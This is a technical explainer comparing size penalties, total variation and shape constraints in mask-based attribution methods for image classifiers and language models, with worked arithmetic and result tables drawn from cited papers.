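*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) replaces the L1 penalty of the earlier rate-distortion method with an L1 budget. It keeps the same prediction term, the distortion, which is the expected squared change in the class score when random noise fills the removed part of the input.

They search with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which treats the prediction term as linear at each step and finds the best mask within the budget under that assumption. For a budget of k, this is a 0/1 mask v with ones at up to k elements, those where the gradient predicts the largest improvement. The current mask then moves part of the way towards it:

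m ← m + η(v − m)

Any mix of two masks within an L1 budget is also within the budget, so the search needs no projection.

Macdonald and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest mask within the budget. The size and prediction terms were the same as for Frank–Wolfe, so only the search algorithm differed. They tested each mask by keeping the input elements in order of importance, filling the rest with noise and measuring the distortion. Frank–Wolfe was slightly better on handwritten digits. It was considerably better on STL-10, a set of colour photographs, where it stayed ahead until the test kept about 40% of the input.

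The penalised masks for the photographs were closest in sparsity to those with a budget of 2,000 out of 150,528 input values, but were less concentrated on one part of the animal, especially in a picture of a horse. A penalty and a budget on the same norm have the same best masks, so this difference probably comes from the search, or from the masks matching only roughly in size.

A mask optimised for one budget had low distortion at that size and did worse at others. Macdonald and colleagues therefore averaged the masks from 15 budgets, between 1.3% and 33% of the input. The averaged mask beat the penalised mask at every size on the photographs. However, the average combines 15 searches, while the penalised method ran with a single weight. The experiment does not include the fair comparison, which would average masks from 15 penalty weights.

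They also learned an ordering directly by minimising the average distortion over all possible budgets, estimated at each step from 40 random budgets. The ordering did best on the digits, but it requires a matrix with one row and one column per input element. A digit of 784 pixels needs about 600,000 entries and a photograph about 23 billion, so they did not run it on photographs.

### Random budgets in language models

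*Matryoshka attribution* learns an ordering with only one score per element. Its masks cover the components of a language model, such as attention heads or single neurons, and the fill is the value that a component takes on a contrasting prompt. Each training step draws a budget k at random from 1 to n − 1, where n is the number of components, and computes the mask

m_i = σ(s_i + c)

Here s_i is the score of component i, σ is the sigmoid, and c is the number that makes the mask values sum to the budget k. A bisection search finds c. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a budget of 2 gives c = −0.5 and mask values of 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. A budget of 1 gives mask values of 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05. Raising the budget raises every value but keeps the components in the same order, so the k highest-scoring components always include the selection for any smaller k.

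This is an L1 budget that changes at every step. It allows dimming during training, but evaluation keeps the k highest-scoring components whole and masks the rest completely.

The main test is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one as a growing share of its components is kept. This preference is scaled so that the fully masked model is at 0 and the full model is at 1, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. On the benchmark's secret test set, with masks on the links between components, *Matryoshka attribution* scores 5.6, and the next best entry scores 1.95.

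A score above 1 means that partial selections produce a stronger preference for the right answer than the full model does, as when the crop of the porcupine scored higher than the whole picture. The method trains on the same preference that the benchmark measures, so it can find selections that exaggerate it. Large selections also account for most of the area, and a random order gets about 0.25. *Matryoshka attribution* therefore adds a compactness measure, which is the share of cases in which the selection still produces a preference for the right answer, averaged over selection sizes on a logarithmic scale.

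Two of its baselines, DBM and Node Pruning, learn masks with the size terms from earlier sections. DBM puts an L1 penalty on a sigmoid mask, while Node Pruning uses hard concrete gates and a multiplier that steers the expected L0 norm towards a target. Input-times-gradient multiplies each component's gradient by the change in the component's value, without searching for a mask. The table averages results over 12 model-task pairs for heads and larger blocks, and over eight tasks for neurons. DBM and Node Pruning ran at one sparsity setting.

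| Method | Size term | Area score, heads and blocks | Compactness, heads and blocks | Area score, neurons | Compactness, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | None | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| DBM | L1 penalty | 1.48 | 0.31 | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Node Pruning | L0 target | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| *Matryoshka attribution* | Random budget | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.22 | 0.56 |

According to the paper's summary, both mask-learning baselines were less compact than input-times-gradient at a fixed sparsity. This holds for neurons, but the averages for heads and blocks show the opposite. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between the two prompts, reached a compactness of 0.60 on neurons, so even the random budget did not beat every gradient method there.

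Training the baselines at a single sparsity setting puts them at a disadvantage, because the test covers all sizes. The paper therefore trained them at several settings and, for each test size, used a run that selected no more components than that size allowed. This took about 50 times as much computation as *Matryoshka attribution*. On heads and blocks, it reduced DBM's deficit in the area score from 0.59 to 0.21 and Node Pruning's from 0.44 to 0.21. At least half of the original gap thus came from testing masks at sizes they had not been optimised for, which was also the weakness of single budgets on photographs.

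The rest of the gap cannot be attributed to the size term, because the baselines differ in other ways. DBM divides its scores by a temperature that falls from 50 to 0.1 during training, while Node Pruning adds random noise to its gates. Both have their own learning rates, and on heads and blocks both trained for 3,000 steps, compared with 500 for *Matryoshka attribution*. For the same reasons, the table does not show whether L1 or L0 is better. Node Pruning is more compact than DBM on heads and blocks, but less compact on neurons.

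The paper's ablations are better controlled. One draws the budget uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which makes small budgets more common. With 10,000 components, about half of the draws would be below 100, compared with 1% of ordinary uniform draws. On neurons, this change alone lowered the area score from 6.22 to 3.90 and raised compactness from 0.56 to about 0.62. The distribution of budgets therefore determines which selection sizes the ordering works best for.

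Another ablation uses a straight-through estimator to remove dimming, so the model runs with the top k components fully on and the rest fully off. The area score on validation data fell from 2.06 to 1.96 for heads and blocks but rose from 6.59 to 6.88 for graph links. Dimming during training made little difference here, perhaps because the scores can't converge to a single soft mask when the budget changes at every step.

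### Penalties that aim at a size

A penalty can also have a target size. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) compared four versions of a text system in which an explainer network selects sentences and a predictor, trained alongside it, receives only those sentences. One version has no size term, one has an L0 penalty, one has an L0 penalty that stops once the selection shrinks to a target share π, and one has a KL term.

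The KL term measures how far each sentence's probability of selection is from π. For a probability θ, it is

θ·ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ)·ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.1, the KL term is 0 at θ = 0.1, about 0.11 at θ = 0 and 2.30 at θ = 1. For a document of ten sentences, selecting one with certainty and excluding the other nine adds 3.25 in total, while giving every sentence a probability of 0.1 adds nothing. An L0 penalty is the same in both cases, because both select one sentence on average. With the KL term, a sentence's probability moves away from 0.1 only if this lowers the prediction loss enough to offset the added penalty.

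At test time, every version kept the same share of sentences, those with the highest probabilities, so the comparison isolates the size term's effect on training. The table gives the F1 score for the predictor's answers.

| Task | No size term | L0 penalty | L0 penalty with target | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.3 | **84.7** |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 60.1 | 59.7 | 61.7 | **62.1** |
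| Film reviews (Movies) | 78.2 | 78.6 | 81.8 | **84.0** |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | **65.2** |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 43.0 | 38.9 | 44.7 | **46.3** |

The plain L0 penalty was hardly better than no size term, and on medical trials it was 4.1 points worse. Stopping the penalty at the target helped on every task. Paranjape and colleagues conclude that norm penalties enforce sparsity too directly, which lowers accuracy. On four of six datasets, the sentences selected with the plain penalty also agreed less with human annotations than those selected with no size term. Those selected with the KL term agreed most on all six.

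These results concern a predictor that learns from whatever the explainer selects. If the penalty removes useful sentences early in training, the predictor never learns to use them. A fixed model is already trained and does not have this problem, so the plain penalty may do less harm in explaining it.

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, tested size terms with a fixed model. Their VisionMask trains an explainer network for agents that play video games, with one mask for each possible action. The size term, which they call L1, is the distance between the mask's average value and a target:

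|average(m) − a|

They prefer it to the area bounds of Stalder and colleagues because the mask for an action the agent did not choose should be allowed to be empty. Yet the formula also penalises an empty mask. With a = 0.1, mask averages of 0 and 0.2 both receive a penalty of 0.1. A mask with every value at 0.1 receives no penalty, so the term does not discourage dimming.

In the Super Mario Bros results below, "same action" is the percentage of cases in which the agent still chooses its original action when given only the masked image. Sparseness is the Gini index of the mask values, which is high when a few pixels account for most of the total.

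| Size and smoothness terms | Same action | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 56.5 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| L1 distance to target | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 62.3 |
| Area bounds | 95.6 | 64.3 | 21.1 | 73.8 |
| L1 distance and total variation | 95.6 | 64.6 | 20.7 | 60.5 |

Adding a size term had a much larger effect than the choice between the L1 distance and the area bounds. The L1 distance was 3.3 points better on insertion, while the area bounds gave sparser masks, as expected from a term that pushes sorted values towards 0 and 1. The fill colour and the explainer network mattered more than the choice of size term. Insertion fell from 67.5 to 51.7 with a black fill instead of the game's background colour, and to about 57 with a different explainer network.

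In a separate set of runs, Zuo and colleagues varied the target *a*. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered sparseness from 79.0 to 48.1 but did not change the insertion score (57.0) or the deletion score (19.5), which depend only on how the pixels are ranked.

The total variation penalty slightly worsened both insertion and deletion for VisionMask, whereas it helped *SSplain* on the retinal images. *SSplain* optimises each pixel's value separately, so only the total variation term in its objective ties neighbouring pixels together. VisionMask generates its masks with a segmentation network that computes a coarse map and enlarges it, which already makes neighbouring values similar.

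## Total variation: penalising the mask's boundary

The size terms compared so far ignore where the kept pixels lie. Total variation depends on it, because it compares each mask value with its neighbours. For the pixel in column i and row j, write

h = m(i+1, j) − m(i, j)

v = m(i, j+1) − m(i, j)

Three forms are common:

- anisotropic: the sum of |h| + |v| over all pixels
- isotropic: the sum of √(h² + v²)
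- squared: the sum of h² + v²

Differences across the image border are set to 0. All three forms of TV are zero when the mask is all ones or all zeros, so TV cannot replace the size term. Replacing m by 1 − m only flips the signs of h and v, so TV penalises preservation and deletion masks in the same way.

### Origin in image denoising

Rudin, Osher and Fatemi (1992), in *Nonlinear total variation based noise removal algorithms*, introduced TV to clean noisy pictures. Given a noisy picture y, their method looks for the picture u that minimises

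λ·TV(u) + ½·(sum of (u − y)²)

Noise makes neighbouring pixels differ at random, which raises TV, so penalising TV removes the noise. Older methods penalised the squared differences instead. *An introduction to Total Variation for Image Analysis* (Chambolle, Caselles and colleagues, 2009) explains why those methods blur the outlines of objects. In a continuous picture, a sharp jump makes the squared-gradient penalty infinite, so the cleaned picture cannot contain one. TV penalises a jump only in proportion to its height.

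Suppose a line of length 1 is 0 on the left half and 1 on the right. With a weight of 0.1 on TV and 1 on the squared error, the best result is 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right. The jump stays sharp but loses a fifth of its height. Small details lose more of their height. Estrela, Magalhães and Saotome (2016), in *Total Variation Applications in Computer Vision*, note that TV preserves image edges but still removes textures and fine detail.

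### Differences between the formulas on a pixel grid

Rotating a continuous image doesn't change its isotropic TV, but it can change its anisotropic TV, which adds up horizontal and vertical steps separately. The anisotropic form therefore counts a boundary at 45 degrees as about 1.41 times its true length. However, Getreuer (2012) points out in *Rudin–Osher–Fatemi Total Variation Denoising using Split Bregman* that the anisotropic form allows exact algorithms that do not work for the isotropic one.

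On a grid, even the isotropic form depends somewhat on direction. With the differences defined above, each step of a staircase boundary along one diagonal adds √2 to the penalty, because h and v are nonzero at the same pixel. Along the other diagonal, each step adds 2, because h and v are nonzero at different pixels.

Central differences, which compare the pixels on either side of a pixel, are symmetric, but Getreuer warns that they miss thin structures. In a mask whose columns alternate between 0 and 1, the two pixels beside any pixel are equal, so the central differences are all zero and the total variation computed from them is zero, as it would be for a uniform mask.

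Isotropic TV also has no derivative where the mask is flat, so some algorithms use √(ε² + h² + v²) with a small ε. This behaves like the squared form when differences are well below ε and like the absolute form when they are larger.

### The boundary length of a 0/1 mask

In a 0/1 mask, every difference between neighbouring pixels is 0 or ±1, so anisotropic TV is the length of the mask's boundary, counted in pixel sides that separate kept pixels from removed ones. The squared form gives the same number, because the square of 0 or ±1 equals its absolute value. The table compares four ways of arranging 16 kept pixels away from the image's border.

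| Arrangement | L0 norm | L1 norm | Anisotropic or squared TV | Isotropic TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 block | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15.4 |
| Outline of a 5×5 square | 16 | 16 | 32 | 30.8 |
| Straight line | 16 | 16 | 34 | 33.4 |
| Isolated pixels | 16 | 16 | 64 | 54.6 |

The outline has 20 sides along its outer boundary and 12 around its hole. Each isolated pixel adds four sides to the boundary. L0 and L1 are the same for all four masks, while TV is four times as large for the scattered pixels as for the block.

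TV measures the length of a mask's boundary, not its area. In a 224 by 224 picture, a mask that keeps the left half has a TV of 224, the same as one that keeps 56 isolated pixels. Sides that lie on the picture's border add nothing, so a 4 by 4 block in the corner has a TV of only 8.

The anisotropic TV of a soft mask is the average boundary length of the 0/1 masks obtained by thresholding it at every level from 0 to 1. For example, a single row with the values 0, 0.4, 0.2, 1 and 0 has a TV of 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.4. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4 give two pieces with four end points in total, and all other thresholds give one piece with two end points, so the average is 0.2·4 + 0.8·2 = 2.4. Chambolle and colleagues call the general version of this rule the co-area formula.

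The rule implies that, when evidence adds up linearly, rounding an optimal soft mask at any threshold gives an optimal 0/1 mask. The L1 norm is also the average number of kept pixels over all thresholds, and linear evidence averages in the same way, so the soft mask's objective is the average of the objectives of its thresholded versions. If the soft mask is optimal, none of these versions can be better, so all of them must be equally good. Chambolle and colleagues prove this for the continuous case. TV therefore adds no rounding problem of its own, and because it is convex, it creates no local optima. A real classifier does not add up evidence linearly, so the guarantee does not hold for it.

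### Why the squared form rewards blur

The three forms differ when the mask is soft. Suppose a row of mask values rises from 0 to 1 in n equal steps. Each step has height 1/n, so a penalty that raises differences to the power p adds up to n·(1/n)^p = n^(1−p).

| Steps from 0 to 1 | Absolute (p = 1) | Squared (p = 2) | Cubed (p = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
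| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.016 |

The absolute form gives a sharp boundary and a gradual one the same penalty. The squared form gives a boundary that fades over eight equal steps one-eighth the penalty of a sharp one. L1 does not counteract this, because a ramp centred on the old boundary has the same sum as the sharp step. When the squared form is combined with L1, only the prediction term can keep the mask sharp.

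Dabkowski and Gal use the squared form and Fong and Vedaldi use the cubed form, but both call it total variation. The exponent is probably part of why masks fitted to single pictures come out blurry, since the same weight on absolute differences would not favour blur.

Image segmentation has the same problem. Wang and Yeung (2014), in *A Compact Linear Programming Relaxation for Binary Sub-modular MRF*, label each region of a picture as object or background, using values between 0 and 1. Penalising squared differences made the labels fade across the object's boundary, leaving its position ambiguous. A penalty close to absolute TV kept the change in labels sharp and gave better segmentations at almost every threshold they tried.

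Higher powers also penalise faint speckle less. Suppose every second element of a 28 by 28 mask, as on a chessboard, is 0.1 lower than its neighbours. The mask has 1,512 pairs of neighbours, each with a difference of 0.1, so its TV is about 151 in the absolute form, 15 in the squared form and 1.5 in the cubed form. With Fong and Vedaldi's weight of 0.01, the cubed penalty adds only 0.015 to the objective, while the absolute penalty would add 1.5, which is more than the largest possible fall in the class probability. The almost invisible mask that defeated the classifier on a tabby cat is the kind of pattern that a high power barely penalises.

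### What total variation erases and what it fills in

Suppose each pixel of a region adds g to the prediction term when kept, L1 charges λ1 per pixel, and TV charges λ2 per unit of boundary. Adding one pixel to a 0/1 mask creates a new side for each removed neighbour and deletes an old one for each kept neighbour. With k kept neighbours, the boundary grows by 4 − 2k, so keeping the pixel pays if

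g > λ1 + λ2·(4 − 2k)

For λ1 = 0.1 and λ2 = 0.5, the required evidence is:

| Kept neighbours | Change in boundary | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | +2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −4 | −1.9 |

To stay in the mask, an isolated pixel must improve the prediction 21 times as much as it would under L1 alone. A pixel with four kept neighbours stays in the mask even if it harms the prediction, as long as the harm is below 1.9.

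The fate of a whole region depends on the ratio of its area to its boundary. Take a disc of radius R with evidence g per pixel and no evidence around it. Keeping the disc gains (g − λ1)·πR² and costs λ2·2πR, so it survives only if

R > 2λ2/(g − λ1)

Keeping part of the disc does not help. A shape of area A has a boundary of at least 2√(πA), so it adds at least 2λ2√(πA) − (g − λ1)·A to the objective. As A grows, this expression first rises and then falls, so it is lowest at either the empty mask or the full disc. Chambolle and colleagues use the same argument for denoising, where a white disc on black keeps a brightness of 1 − 2λ/R and vanishes when R is below 2λ.

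With g = 0.3 and the weights above, the threshold radius is 5. The best mask omits a disc of radius 4, which would gain 10.1 but add a boundary penalty of 12.6, and keeps a disc of radius 6, which gains 22.6 and adds a penalty of 18.8.

A strip of width w and length L gains (g − λ1)·wL and costs 2λ2·(L + w). When L is much larger than w, the ends hardly matter, and the strip survives only if

w > 2λ2/(g − λ1)

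For a long strip, the threshold is the same number, but it applies to the full width instead of the radius. A strip 4 pixels wide and 1,000 long gains 800 but incurs a penalty of 1,004, so TV erases its 4,000 pixels of positive evidence, although it keeps a 113-pixel disc of the same strength. Whiskers, wires and insect legs are at risk however long they are. They survive only if their evidence per pixel is strong enough, which for this strip means a g above 0.251.

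TV also alters shapes. Chambolle and colleagues show that the best result for a square has rounded corners. In the mask problem, the corner radius is λ2/(g − λ1), or 2.5 pixels here, and the square survives if its side exceeds about 9.4 pixels. These results use the true boundary length, which isotropic TV approximates. Anisotropic TV does not round the corners of an upright square, because removing a corner pixel does not shorten a boundary measured along pixel edges, but it does flatten discs at the top, bottom and sides.

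Holes follow a similar rule with the opposite effect. If the pixels in a round hole of radius r have no influence on the prediction, filling it adds λ1·πr² to the penalty and removes λ2·2πr. Filling such a hole lowers the total penalty whenever its radius is below 2λ2/λ1, which is 10 pixels with these weights. In the 5×5 outline, filling the centre adds 9 pixels and removes 12 units of boundary, so the total penalty falls by 5.1. A solid region in such a mask therefore does not show that the classifier used its interior.

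The squared form has no such threshold. If an isolated pixel has value m and its neighbours stay at 0, the net gain is (g − λ1)·m − 4λ2·m², which is highest at m = (g − λ1)/(8λ2). With the numbers above, the pixel stays in the mask at 0.05 instead of disappearing. The squared form dims small regions and spreads them out, and whether they remain depends on the threshold applied later.

### L1 and total variation together: the fused lasso

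Statisticians call the sum of L1 and absolute TV the fused lasso. The lasso is regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Tibshirani, Saunders and colleagues (2005), in *Sparsity and smoothness via the fused lasso*, added the L1 norm of the differences between successive coefficients, for data whose features have a natural order. *Properties and refinements of the fused lasso* (2008) explains that TV makes the solution blocky and L1 makes it sparse. The blocks arise because the absolute value has a corner at zero, so many neighbouring coefficients are exactly equal.

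Applying the penalty to images only requires a wider definition of neighbour. *Efficient Implementations of the Generalized Lasso Dual Path Algorithm* (2014) defines the penalty on any graph, with one difference per edge. The solution is then constant over connected groups of nodes. A pixel grid is one such graph, and so is a row of words in which each word's only neighbours are the words before and after it. The paper uses "fused lasso" only for the penalty on differences and calls the version with the added L1 term the "sparse fused lasso".

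The L1 penalty suits masks better than pictures. *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (2007) uses the two-dimensional fused lasso to denoise images, but the L1 penalty makes no sense for one of them because zero is not a natural baseline for brightness. In a preservation mask, zero means the pixel is removed, which is the state a size penalty should favour.

Sarpong and Commey still write Fong and Vedaldi's objective in this form. Fong and Vedaldi's default weights are 0.0001 for L1 and 0.01 for TV, on a mask of 28 by 28 elements. Removing a sharp block of 10 by 10 elements therefore adds 0.01 to the L1 penalty and 0.4 to the TV penalty. The TV penalty would be larger for any sharp square block less than 400 elements wide, and the mask is only 28 wide. Blurring the block's boundary reduces the TV penalty, but with these weights TV probably still does more than L1 to keep the mask small.

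### Low-resolution masks

A TV penalty raises the loss for a ragged mask but does not rule it out, so the search may still settle on one that fools the classifier. Fong and Vedaldi show a deletion mask, made with a constant fill and their default weights, that adds sharp shapes to the sky instead of removing the pole it should have hidden. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists three protections in their method against such adversarial solutions: the TV term, a low-resolution mask, and small random shifts of the image during the search.

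The method optimises only the 28 by 28 mask, then enlarges it by a factor of eight to 224 by 224 and blurs it with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 5 pixels. This leaves 784 numbers to optimise instead of 50,176, and the smallest region the mask can switch on or off is a soft patch about 8 pixels wide. The blur also compensates for the weakness of the cubed penalty by reducing the faint chessboard pattern described above to a few per cent of its strength before it reaches the classifier.

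The random shifts move the image by up to 3 pixels while the mask stays in place, so a mask that works only when it lines up exactly with the image scores badly on average. Fong and Vedaldi reason that a simple, regular mask cannot fit the network's quirks.

Dabkowski and Gal also treat upsampling as a way to smooth the mask. Their explainer network produces a mask at a quarter of the image's width and height, which is then enlarged by bilinear interpolation. This turns a jump between two adjacent mask elements into a ramp several pixels wide.

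A coarse grid limits how fine the mask can be but does not keep it connected. It can represent sixteen isolated elements as easily as a block of sixteen, so the search still needs the TV penalty to favour the block. The grid also prevents the mask from closely following a thin or intricate object, even where the classifier responds to that shape.

### The smooth-mask operator

Fong and colleagues wanted to remove the TV weight along with the L1 weight, so their search allows only masks that are smooth by construction. It optimises an auxiliary mask a, then uses a to compute the mask applied to the classifier's input.

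Ordinary blurring would replace each value by a weighted average of its surroundings. In one dimension, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, a single 1 among zeros becomes 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. No pixel is fully kept any more, which conflicts with the aim of a nearly binary mask. The smooth-mask operator takes a maximum instead:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·a(v)

Here u and v are pixel positions, and the kernel k is 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. If k is 0.5 one pixel from the centre, the single 1 becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, so the peak keeps its value while the values around it decrease gradually.

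Fong and colleagues prove that the final mask m is nowhere lower than the auxiliary mask a, so a pixel that is 1 in a is also 1 in m. They also prove that m never changes faster than the kernel k. Each product k(u − v)·a(v) changes with u at most as fast as k, since a(v) is at most 1, and taking the maximum of several such functions cannot make the result steeper. If the kernel changes by at most 0.1 per pixel, the mask takes at least 10 pixels to fall from 1 to 0.

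A maximum is inconvenient to optimise because only the largest product receives a gradient. The method replaces it with a smooth maximum, a weighted average in which each value f has a weight proportional to exp(f/T), with 1/T set to about 20. For the values 0.9 and 0.8, the weights are 88% and 12%, so the search can adjust both. With a very large T, the result would be close to the plain average, which dampens peaks.

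TV allows sharp boundaries and penalises their length, whereas the operator prevents sharp boundaries without penalising length. The operator therefore allows several separate patches as readily as one. Each element of the auxiliary mask produces a disc that is flat in the middle and fades at the rim. If the discs had a radius of 10 pixels, a mask covering 5% of a 224 by 224 picture would have room for about eight of them, anywhere in the picture. The user still chooses how smooth the mask should be, but does so by setting a kernel width in pixels, which is easier to interpret than a penalty weight.

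Fong and colleagues tested the complete method with the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of an explanation lies on an object of the right class. With a VGG-16 classifier, the method scored higher than Grad-CAM on PASCAL (88.0% against 86.6%) but lower on COCO (51.5% against 54.2%). Fong and Vedaldi's older method was not competitive. The test does not isolate the operator's effect, because the area constraint is also new and the maps come from adding several masks and blurring the sum.

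### A single closed outline

Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, go further and optimise an outline instead of a grid of mask values. The outline has a centre and a radius r that varies with the direction θ:

r(θ) = r0 + Re(w1·e^(iθ) + w2·e^(2iθ) + … + wK·e^(Kiθ))

This is a circle with K waves added around its rim. Wave k has k peaks, and the complex number wk sets its height and position. The two coordinates of the centre, the base radius r0 and the K complex numbers make 2K + 3 parameters, or 13 with K = 5, the setting in the main experiments. The published implementation also keeps the radius within fixed limits.

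A pixel at distance ρ from the centre has a mask value of σ(τ·(r(θ) − ρ)), where σ is the sigmoid. This value is near 1 inside the outline and near 0 outside. The sharpness τ rises from 1 to 100 during the search. At first the boundary is so soft that pixels across most of the picture influence the gradient, which lets the outline move towards a distant object. By the end the mask is almost binary.

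The prediction term compares embeddings, the vectors that the network computes before its final output. It rewards a kept part whose embedding points in the same direction as that of the original picture, and a removed part whose embedding does not. Two penalties accompany it:

- The size penalty is the share of the picture inside the outline. Its weight is 1/(1 − c), up to a maximum of 5, where c is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the kept part and the original. The weight is 1 at c = 0, 2 at c = 0.5 and 5 from c = 0.8 upwards, so the pressure to shrink is strongest while the mask preserves the embedding well.
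- The shape penalty is the sum of k²·|wk|². A wave of height 0.1 costs 0.01 if it has one peak and 0.25 if it has five.

Up to a constant factor, the shape penalty is the average squared slope of r(θ), so it is a squared roughness penalty on the outline instead of the mask. It is zero for a circle of any size, whereas the circle's TV grows with its radius.

The region is always one piece without holes. It is also star-convex, which means that a straight line from the centre to any point in the region stays inside it. Isolated pixels and the 5×5 outline are therefore impossible, whatever the classifier responds to.

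Karimzadeh and colleagues compared the contours with other methods on 100 ImageNet pictures and 100 COCO pictures. They explained two models, a ResNet-50 trained with labels and a vision transformer trained without them (DINO). Relevance mass is the share of an explanation's total weight that falls inside a hand-drawn box or outline of the object. If that annotation contains K pixels, relevance rank is the share of the K top-ranked pixels that fall inside it. "Smooth mask" is the method of Fong and colleagues.

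| Pictures and network | Mass, smooth mask | Mass, contour | Rank, smooth mask | Rank, contour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.46 | **0.48** |
| COCO, DINO | 0.54 | **0.65** | 0.45 | **0.48** |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | **0.81** | 0.78 | **0.64** | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.76 | **0.81** | **0.62** | 0.60 |

The contours did better on COCO, and the results on ImageNet were mixed. The 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap in every row. Since both methods were run on the same pictures, a picture-by-picture comparison would have been more informative, but the paper does not include one. Measuring agreement with an annotated object also favours a method that can only produce compact, filled regions, because most objects have that shape.

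The faithfulness test avoids this bias by measuring how the network's output changes when the highlighted pixels change. The contours had no clear advantage on this test. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the contours scored 0.05 and the smooth mask scored 0.09. For DINO, the contours scored 0.045 and the smooth mask −0.052 in the main results, but the appendix reports −0.033 and 0.010 for the same comparison, which reverses the order.

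The search was stable. Outlines that started from nine different places in a picture all ended on the same object, with small differences in shape. Despite using far fewer parameters, the search took about 8.6 seconds per picture, compared with 6.1 for the smooth mask.

The outline must enclose any uninformative pixels that lie between informative ones, and it cannot follow deep concavities. It also fits elongated objects poorly, because a few waves around a circle cannot trace a long, thin shape. Karimzadeh and colleagues report that contours do worse than pixel masks on fine-grained classes, where the evidence may be a small detail. For images with several objects, they optimise two or four outlines at once and take the highest mask value at each pixel. This separates objects that lie apart, but elongated objects remain difficult, and in one published example four outlines still fail to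 cover the objects.

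## Why masks without total variation scatter over image edges

Masks fitted without a total variation term tend to break up into outlines, strokes and dots. This is partly because classifiers respond mainly to image edges, which is the usual explanation. The fill also contributes, and some of the scatter has little to do with the edges in the original picture.

### Size penalties ignore position

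Shuffling a mask's values among its pixels leaves every size term described so far unchanged, whatever the image or model. L1 adds up the same numbers, the L0 norm counts the same nonzero values, and the sorted area loss sorts the values first, so their original order doesn't matter. The binarising, entropy and beta terms also depend only on the values, not on where they are in the mask.

A mask that keeps 5% of a 224 by 224 picture has about 2,500 pixels set to 1. Their boundary is 200 pixel sides long if they form a square block, but about 9,500 if they are placed at random, because about 9.5% of the picture's 99,904 pairs of neighbouring pixels would then differ in mask value. Nearly all masks of this size resemble the random one, and a size penalty does not favour the block.

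Without total variation, only the model's response to the masked picture determines where the kept pixels lie. If a classifier responded most strongly to one solid patch, the best L1 mask would be that patch, so shuffle invariance does not cause scatter by itself.

### Outlines need fewer pixels

Suppose a row of 16 pixels has four zeros, then eight ones, then four zeros. Its two image edges lie between pixels 4 and 5 and between pixels 12 and 13. If the class score depends on a detector that subtracts neighbouring pixels and needs the original pair at each edge, then pixels 6 to 11 are redundant, because the difference between equal neighbours is zero.

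| Kept pixels | Size | Boundary | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two pairs: 4, 5, 12 and 13 | 4 | 4 | 4λ1 + 4λ2 |
| The filled interval: 4 to 13 | 10 | 2 | 10λ1 + 2λ2 |

Here λ1 is the weight on size and λ2 is the weight on total variation. Filling the gap adds 6λ1 to the penalty and subtracts 2λ2, so it lowers the total penalty only if λ2 exceeds 3λ1. With λ2 = 0, the mask stays on the edges however small λ1 is.

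In two dimensions, larger objects give outline masks an even greater advantage. Around a bright square of side s, a band with one pixel on each side of the outline contains 8s pixels. That is 400 pixels for s = 50, compared with 2,704 for the filled shape, and 800 for s = 100, compared with 10,404. Filling in the band lowers the total penalty only if λ2 is above λ1·(s − 2)/4, which is 12λ1 for the smaller square and 24.5λ1 for the larger one.

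The arithmetic is exact, but it relies on an assumed detector. Early filters in convolutional networks often respond to local contrast, so the class score plausibly gains most per pixel at image edges. However, later layers also combine colours, textures and shapes. A mask for a textured object may cover its interior, because a textured surface has contrast everywhere.

### The effect of a blurred fill

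A blurred fill can push a mask towards image edges even if the model has no contrast detector. The marginal benefit of a pixel, as the section on L1 explained, is the model's gradient times the difference between the original pixel and the fill. Suppose the fill replaces each pixel in the row by the average of the five pixels around it:

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
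| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fill | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The fill equals the original from pixel 7 to pixel 10, so masking those pixels changes nothing. Any positive λ1 therefore removes them from a preservation mask, even if the model only adds up brightness, and only pixels 3 to 6 and 11 to 14 can stay. A deletion mask is also limited to those pixels, because deleting pixels 7 to 10 adds to the size penalty without lowering the score.

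This result is also derived and holds for any network, so a hole in the mask in the middle of an object may mean only that the blurred fill looks like the original there.

### Masks that follow real edges

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that unsmoothed masks follow real image edges. Its method, FGVis, optimises a separate mask value for every pixel and colour channel, with an L1 penalty and no smoothness term. It replaces masked values with a uniform grey, the average colour of the training data.

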